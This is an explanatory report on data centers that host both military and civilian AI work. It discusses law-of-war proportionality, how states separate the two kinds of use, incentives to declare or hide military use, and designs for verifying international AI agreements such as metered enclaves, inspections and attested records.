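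The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not count damage to the civilian parts of a military objective separately in the calculation, at least if it can't hit one part without damaging the rest. The attacker must still count harm to people inside and to neighboring buildings. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, holds that damage to the civilian parts counts too. On this view, the attacker would have to count any servers it could identify as purely civilian and consider narrower methods, such as a cyberattack on the military servers or a strike on one part of the building.

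The two views differ greatly for a mixed site. Suppose the gigawatt site whose defense enclave uses 2 percent of the power is all in one building. If the whole site is worth $35 billion, the low end of the estimates, the civilian part is worth about $34 billion. On the ICRC's view, an attacker judging proportionality must count the destruction of all of that part, while on the American and Israeli view the attacker need not count any of it. The views differ less if the site consists of twenty separate buildings and the attacker knows which one holds the enclave, because the attacker can hit that building and the others are more clearly separate objects.

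The Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at West Point, has published a third approach, which treats a data center as several objects that an attacker would have to assess separately: the building and its support systems, the servers, and the data and applications. This fits the way clouds work better than the other views do, but a missile strike can't keep these parts separate. Moffet and Travers are stricter, concluding that bombing a shared data center risks being indiscriminate even when some of its servers are used for military work.

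The loss of civilian services may carry less legal weight than one would expect. Lawyers agree that inconvenience alone doesn't count, but they haven't settled whether a system that stops working without physical damage does. By Just Security's reading, trouble reaching a bank account in Dubai matters only if it leads to something physical, such as severe hunger. Lawyers also dispute whether data is an "object" whose loss counts. Under either view, a hospital's loss of patient records could count if someone's health suffered and the attacker could have foreseen it. But outsiders seldom know which services a data center hosts, so much of the harm may be legally unforeseeable.

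A declaration could supply some of that knowledge. If a state declares that one building on a campus holds its enclave and another hosts hospital systems, an attacker can't easily claim not to have known what either building was used for. A single entry for the whole campus wouldn't protect the civilian buildings in this way, because it wouldn't distinguish them from the enclave.

### Separating one's own civilians from military work

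Defending states must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. Just Security describes three ways to do this at data centers.

The armed forces can avoid commercial data centers altogether. South Korea's Defense Integrated Data Center is the usual example, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data or services. But armed forces that do this lose access to the best technology. Israel argues that large technology companies supply it with advanced chips and storage that state-owned centers could not.

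A state can also rent from commercial providers but keep the military work in separate buildings or units, such as the containers that Amazon sells to the Pentagon. Separation by software would not protect civilian servers from an attack, though it may satisfy the Pentagon's security rules. Even keeping dedicated military servers in a locked cage offers little protection to the civilian racks beside it, because fire and water from fire hoses can spread to them.

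If neither is feasible, the state can choose which civilian work shares the building. It might put military AI alongside a video-streaming service rather than at a site that supports hospitals or banks. A provider that automatically moves workloads between sites would have to restrict where the workloads can go.

How far the duty goes is disputed, mostly because states need only do what is "feasible", and they may consider the success of their military operations when deciding what that is. Moffet and Travers argue that states must physically separate the two kinds of data center, just as they may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR treats this as an open question, and also asks how far the duty should fall on the state that hosts the building, the state that uses it or the company that owns it. In the Gulf, the host, user and owner may each be from a different country.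 Separation is also harder there because local laws require certain government data, and often government contractors' data, to stay in the country, which may have only a few large sites.

Separating military and civilian uses is much easier to plan before a data center is built. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) stress in *Data Centers at War* that where data centers are placed in peacetime may determine the risks to civilians in war. By that standard, the US Army's leasing program is questionable because it could put civilian customers' data on military bases.

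### Why a state might lie or stay silent

A state filling in a declaration has three choices about military use: admit it, deny it or leave it out. An example with invented numbers shows how the risk of attack affects the decision. Suppose a mixed site is worth $40 billion and the chance of a major war is 2 percent a year. The expected yearly loss is then

0.02 × chance of a strike during the war × $40 billion

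| Entry | Chance of a strike during a war | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| "Defense work here" | 30% | $240 million |
| No entry about users | 15% | $120 million |
| "Civilian only", and the enemy believes it | 5% | $40 million |

An honest declaration costs this state $120 million a year more than silence, so the state will make one only if reassuring its rivals is worth at least that much. An honest declaration costs $200 million a year more than a successful lie. If the chance of exposure were 5 percent a year, lying would be cheaper on average unless exposure cost more than $4 billion. A false denial would also make honest denials less believable, which would hurt states whose sites are civilian.

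Separation changes the result more than any penalty is likely to. A separate building for the state's 20-megawatt enclave would cost about $800 million at the same rate. Even if declaring it doubled the chance of a strike to 60 percent, the expected loss would be under $10 million a year. The precautions that protect civilians would thus also reduce the expected loss from declaring the enclave. The calculation leaves out the enclave's military value, which might lead a general to prefer hiding it among 490,000 civilian chips even though the law favors separation.

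Companies have their own reasons not to declare military use. Abuwasel advises customers to consider who else uses a building before putting their data there. Ordinary business insurance often excludes acts of war, and providers probably can't recover their losses from the attacker either. In 1898, during its war with Spain, the United States cut a British company's telegraph cables. A tribunal refused compensation in 1923, partly because the company's concession obliged it to carry Spanish government messages. A declaration that a building serves the armed forces would probably help the attacker in a similar case.

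Leaving military use undeclared also does harm, much of it to civilians. An attacker that can't tell which buildings do military work may choose targets by company, as Iran did in its lists, or hit whatever it can reach. The attacker's account of what a building did may then be the only one available. This happened when Ukraine attacked Russian warehouses that President Zelensky said supplied drone components, as Just Security recounts.

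A declaration probably would not have saved the Amazon sites. Iran also hit hotels, airports and Dubai's financial district, and a Revolutionary Guards general said Iran would hit every economic center in the region. An enemy that wants to cause economic damage, or to retaliate for a strike on a power plant, will not give much weight to a "civilian only" entry. The incentive to lie in a declaration is strongest when the enemy tries to obey the law and believes the declarations.

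### Does an attacker already know?

For the most part, declaring the locations of major sites adds little risk, because any capable enemy already knows them. Satellites can find large sites, and Iran, Russia and Ukraine all found their targets without a declaration. The locations of some dedicated military regions are also public, at least roughly. Microsoft says that data centers in Des Moines and northern Virginia serve its two regions reserved for the Pentagon, and Oracle has Pentagon regions in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia.

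The reply is weaker for small sites, which satellites can miss, and for enemies with poor intelligence. A declaration to a hundred states may reach some that could not have compiled the list. The comparison with nuclear bases, whose locations the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged, is also imperfect, because armed forces build such bases with an enemy in mind. UNIDIR observes that companies plan data centers for natural disasters and hackers, not missiles, and that protecting such large buildings would be extremely expensive. The UAE is nonetheless considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

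The reply doesn't hold for declarations of how a building is used. A building's location alone doesn't tell an enemy whether it is worth attacking, and it can't satisfy the two-part test. An official entry stating that the building runs military AI would help with both, and it would let the attacker quote the defender's own words afterward. The risk therefore comes mainly from the entries that other states would find most informative. A state loses little by declaring the address, owner and power of a gigawatt site, but it may lose a good deal by declaring which hall the armed forces use.

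### A digital emblem

A red cross, crescent or crystal on a building shows soldiers that it is a protected medical facility. The ICRC has been developing a digital version that would identify protected medical computers to hackers. In a 2022 study, it considered putting the emblem in a domain name, an IP address or a signed certificate that an attacker's software could check. In 2024, states at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent encouraged the ICRC to continue consulting on the idea.

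A digital emblem could cover part of a data center, at least against hackers, because it would attach to a computer or an online service. A hospital's records could carry it without covering an army's files in the same hall. Certificates would probably suit a shared cloud better than network addresses, because several tenants may use the same address.

A drone strike that sets a data center on fire, however, can't spare one server inside it. An emblem could at most warn the planners of a physical attack that medical services depend on the site, which would make harm to patients easier to foresee. It would create no new protection, because it only marks medical services and certain humanitarian work, which the law already protects. Banks, shops and civilian AI companies would not qualify. To mark a whole data center as civilian, states would have to agree on a new kind of emblem, and someone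 would have to check that no army was using the building.

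## Declarations and inspections designed for mixed sites

Other states will trust a declaration more if they can check it, but their inspectors may also learn things that the host has good reason to hide. In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory of which technologies states can inspect on terms they would accept. Two properties matter most:

- Distinguishability: how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely to detect a violation.
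- Integration: how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors who look closely see a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement.

Inspectors checking a civilian drone factory for armed drones, for example, might also learn how many drones the country could build in a war, which would help an enemy choose targets.

### Evidence from 24 weapon technologies

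Vaynman and Volpe applied the theory to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They counted some more than once because the technology changed over time, which made 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft: agreements with few or no inspections |
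| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear technology: agreements possible, often with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviets used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were easier to tell apart from space rockets, because missiles stood in hardened silos and space rockets had grown larger. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

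By contrast, three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in the late 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators kept asking for the ban to cover the Space Shuttle.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. States accepted inspections anyway because a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about a state's tanks or aircraft.

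Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". Of the five cases in that zone, only biotechnology led to a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone. Any sign that a system is military will probably be deep in its code, and states will not want to show code that could expose other weapons or commercial products.

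The prediction goes further than their evidence. They left out technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve one, such as microprocessors, so AI was not among the 24 technologies. Five cases are also very few, and states probably never had much reason to limit one of them, motor vehicles. In addition, the theory is about treaties that limit weapons. Rivals can tolerate more doubt about a voluntary declaration because they don't give up any weapons in return.

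*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is big, stays in one place and has an obvious purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster of thousands of chips is a visible industrial plant that needs power, cooling and parts from a fragile supply chain, but the same cluster can serve retailers, scientists and intelligence agencies.

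Daley's main example is an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. It applies to every user, so nobody has to determine whether a run is military. But a declaration of a mixed site has to separate military from civilian use, and in that respect a cluster is much more like the fermenter. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also expect data centers to be easier to verify than weapons. They think five years of serious work could make rules on data centers verifiable, but rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent.

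Daley also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Reports on chip use that are harmless individually could together reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's machines are. Other states can store the reports and analyze them later with better AI. A state that fears this will release less, so its rivals will have more doubts and demand more access. Daley proposes "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that the inspected state can check what information leaves the site. He considers it unproven against a determined government.

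### Four designs for one campus

The gigawatt campus from the earlier example has 500,000 chips. The armed forces use 10,000 of them in a 20-megawatt enclave, which in this version has its own building. Civilian agencies use another 5,000 in the ordinary halls. The table shows four ways to declare the campus.

| Design | What the state declares | What others check | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
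| Site list with a banded share | Location, operator, chips, and a government share of 1–5 percent | The site by satellite; the share through an auditor | Government uses 5,000–25,000 chips |
| Capped enclave | A closed building limited to 20 megawatts | Power meter, cables and walls | The most the enclave can compute, if the chip type is known |
| Managed access | The chips in every hall, including the enclave | A sample of chips, and some records | The enclave has 10,000 chips of a named model |
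| Attested records | A rule about how the chips may be used | A test on encrypted records | Whether the operator kept the rule |

### A site list with a banded share

A site list would be the quickest of the four to set up. An auditor whom both sides trust could read the provider's billing records and report only the band for all government use, so a rival could not tell whether the armed forces used 25,000 chips or none. The armed forces could also double the enclave to 20,000 chips without changing the declaration.

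Bands defined by number of chips would be more useful than percentage bands, because one percent of this campus is 5,000 chips, while one percent of a 10-megawatt site is about 50.

A state could also promise to reveal the exact figure later. It would combine the figure with a long random number, run both through a mathematical function and publish the short string that comes out. Nobody can work out the figure from the string, but once the state reveals both numbers, anyone can check that they produce the same string. Harack and colleagues suggest this for sensitive facilities. A delay of, say, two years would make the figure less useful for planning an attack, but nobody could challenge a false figure until then. Even a match would prove only that the state hadn't changed the figure, not that it was true.

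### A closed enclave with a cap

Under this design, inspectors never enter the enclave. They put a meter on its power supply and check that no other cable goes in. If the meter is accurate to 1 percent, the error is 0.2 megawatts, or the power used by about 100 chips. That is far more precise than any outside estimate of the whole campus.

The meter is reliable only if there is no hidden supply, which is easiest to check before the walls are finished. Baker and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, visits facilities during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. They propose the same for data centers.

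A power cap allows more computation as chips improve. By the earlier estimates, 20 megawatts of GB200s do about 1.7 times as much computation as 20 megawatts of H100s. A cap on the number of chips has a similar problem, because one GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as one H100. The states could cap total operations per second instead, but someone would have to check which chips are inside the data center.

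Detailed meter readings could also reveal what the enclave is being used for, since training has a recognizable power pattern and a sudden rise in power use might reveal preparations for an attack. To limit this, the meter could report only whether the enclave had drawn more than 20 megawatts.

The most serious weakness is that the armed forces could also rent chips outside the enclave. Renting 1 percent of the other 490,000 chips would give them 4,900 more, almost half as many as the enclave has. The cap therefore limits military compute on the campus only if the state also promises to keep defense work out of the civilian halls, and checking that promise requires the provider's customer records.

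Harack and colleagues suggest a variant for militaries that don't want to reveal where their chips are. Inspectors would examine and seal a shipping container full of AI hardware at a shared facility. The military could then take it anywhere, as long as sensors kept reporting that nobody had opened it. If each container drew one megawatt, the enclave would need 20 of them.

However, the sensors might reveal where the containers are, because a rival could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and see when each container registered it. Repairs would also be awkward, because a container with broken chips would have to go back for inspection. Harack and colleagues themselves call the idea highly speculative.

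### Managed access to the whole site

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to what is being checked. The host might cover screens, limit the inspectors' time and escort them everywhere, as hosts of nuclear inspections do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists three things to check at a data center: chip identifiers, logs of chip activity and security measures.

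Checking the hardware would take little work. If the operator had secretly moved 1 percent of the declared chips elsewhere, inspectors who looked for 300 chips chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But the sample wouldn't show which of the remaining chips the armed forces were using. The logs might, but the host would be especially reluctant to share those for the enclave.

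A visit to the enclave might reveal less than officials fear. Harack and colleagues argue that an inspector learns little of value by walking past AI hardware, but that a glimpse of an advanced weapon can be very damaging. They advise governments to keep AI hardware and advanced weapons apart, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the same advice. That advice would help on this campus, where the enclave has its own building, but much less on an army base.

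Companies may object as well. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore recommends inspecting only the largest clusters. The gigawatt campus would qualify, so its 20-megawatt enclave would be open to inspection, though the same enclave on its own site might not be.

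The states would also have to agree on how often inspectors can come. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. On a mixed campus, frequent visits matter because an operator can reassign machines within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

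### Records that show only whether a rule was kept

The most ambitious design would let a state prove that it kept a rule without revealing anything else about its work. In the version that Harack and colleagues describe, it would work like this:

1. The chips, or devices on the network between them, produce a short string for each piece of code and data in a job. The strings fix the contents without revealing them.
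2. The operator later sends the full records, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both states have inspected.
3. Software there checks that the records match the strings.
4. It then tests the records against the rule, releases only the result and deletes the records.

The result is useful only if the enclave could have broken the rule in the period covered. Suppose the states agree that no training run in the enclave may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. By the earlier estimates, an enclave of GB200s could exceed that limit within 90 days, so a report that it had not would be informative. An enclave of H100s would need about four months, so a rival would learn nothing from a clean report after 90 days.

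Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if there are enough of them. A rival allowed to ask whether defense used more than half of the chips, then more than a quarter, and so on, could narrow the share to about one part in a thousand with ten questions. The states would therefore need to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them.

Even full records can't show what a job is for. A test could confirm that accounts labeled "defense" used less than 5 percent of the chip-hours, but someone would still have to check that the other accounts were really civilian.

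### Military computing in the verification studies

The main studies of AI verification differ on how to treat military and classified machines. Harack and colleagues include them from the start, assuming that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to govern that work too. They reason that a system secure enough for an army would also be secure enough for companies.

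They would, however, allow a state to exempt a few sites or jobs at first. The number and size of the exemptions would give rivals some indication of the military share of the country's compute. If the state exempted 20 megawatts on the gigawatt campus, its rivals would have a fair idea of the enclave's size even if the state never declared any military use.

Baker and colleagues cover only AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would include the 10,000-chip enclave. They list limits on specialized military models as one possible rule, perhaps enforced by restricting training on weapons data. But they add that small models may be enough for many narrow military tasks, and such models would fall below the size threshold.

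*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves the question more open. It acknowledges that monitoring military data centers creates security risks, but predicts that the danger from AI will outweigh them in most cases. It favors tracking chips from the factory over requiring states to list every data center above, say, 5 megawatts, because such a list could include buildings that run classified networks. Tracking chips would avoid exposing classified sites that have no AI hardware, but it would still expose an enclave like this one.

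### What exists and what states would have to build

The studies date from 2024 and 2025, so some of the technology may have moved on since. The table summarizes their estimates.

| Mechanism | State of development | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras and seals | Available | Managed access, capped enclave |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Available, but of uncertain reliability | All four designs |
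| Security features built into AI chips | On sale, but probably not safe from a major state | Attested records |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Partly existing technology; not ready for this purpose | Attested records |
| Neutral data center | Not yet built | Attested records |
| Sealed containers | A proposal | Capped enclave |

States could therefore begin with lists, meters and visits, while attested records would have to wait. Some of the components for attested records already exist. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined in which chips with built-in security features kept the data confidential during a safety test. But an army would need much stronger protection. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such features from Intel and AMD.

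Estimates differ on how soon separate monitoring devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think several months of focused work might be enough to design, build and install some of them. Baker and colleagues point out that the most thorough version would require changing the hardware that connects the chips, and that precise monitoring could take one device per chip, or millions in all. Both estimates could be right for a single 20-megawatt enclave, which would need at most about 10,000 devices.

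They also differ on whether staff would be a useful source of information. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, and a secret is hard to keep among so many people. Harack and colleagues doubt that whistleblower programs would work for armed forces, which can choose loyal staff and intimidate the rest. Their doubt seems justified for an enclave that only runs or adapts a finished model, because a small team with security clearances could do that work.

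### Is it worth separating military machines?

The best argument for separation is that it makes military computing countable, because a separate building has a limit that inspectors can check with a meter. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the enclave becomes easier to distinguish, much as missiles did when they moved into silos. Armed forces build air-gapped enclaves to protect their own secrets, just as the superpowers built silos for reasons other than reassuring each other. Where an enclave already exists, declaring a cap on it adds fairly little burden.

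Building a closed enclave from scratch costs more than using a shared cloud. Suppose the armed forces need 3,000 chips on an ordinary day and 10,000 in a crisis. On a shared cloud, civilians could use the other 7,000 most of the time. In a closed enclave, those chips would sit idle unless the armed forces found other work for them. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the idle equipment would cost about $560 million. The enclave also gives an enemy a clear target, although an attack on it would harm civilians less than an attack on a shared building.

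The count is also a poor measure of the AI's quality, because the armed forces could license a much better model and run it on the same chips. A cap still limits how much AI they can run at once. With a model like DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier assumptions, 10,000 chips could support about 117,000 agents that each process 10 million tokens a day. That limit would matter for mass surveillance or large-scale cyberattacks, but hardly at all for targeting software that needs only a few racks. Separation is therefore probably worthwhile if rivals mainly fear the scale of military AI, and much less so if they fear what one very good model could do.

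### Agreeing on conduct instead

Since AI may be too hard to inspect, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could agree on how they use it instead of how much they have. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 set a precedent by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production. States could promise not to use AI to attack one another's hospitals or nuclear command systems. This promise would not require them to declare the campus, cap the enclave or admit inspectors.

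The drawback is that other states learn of a violation only after the harm is done. Vaynman and Volpe think this may be tolerable because the alternative is often no agreement. Late detection is easier to accept for a limited attack than for one that disables a country's defenses. Daley similarly argues that detecting a forbidden training run gives monitors no warning if someone has already copied the finished model.

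States could try to build the promise into the models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers training models to refuse to carry out a military first strike, and estimates that developing this would take from 1 to 100 years. Other states would also have to confirm that the armed forces were running the model trained this way, so they would again need trustworthy records from inside the enclave.

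Some violations would be hard to recognize even afterward. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn who was responsible. If states agreed that a person must approve every strike, the damage would look the same whether or not a person had approved the strike, and only the attacker would have records showing whether someone did.
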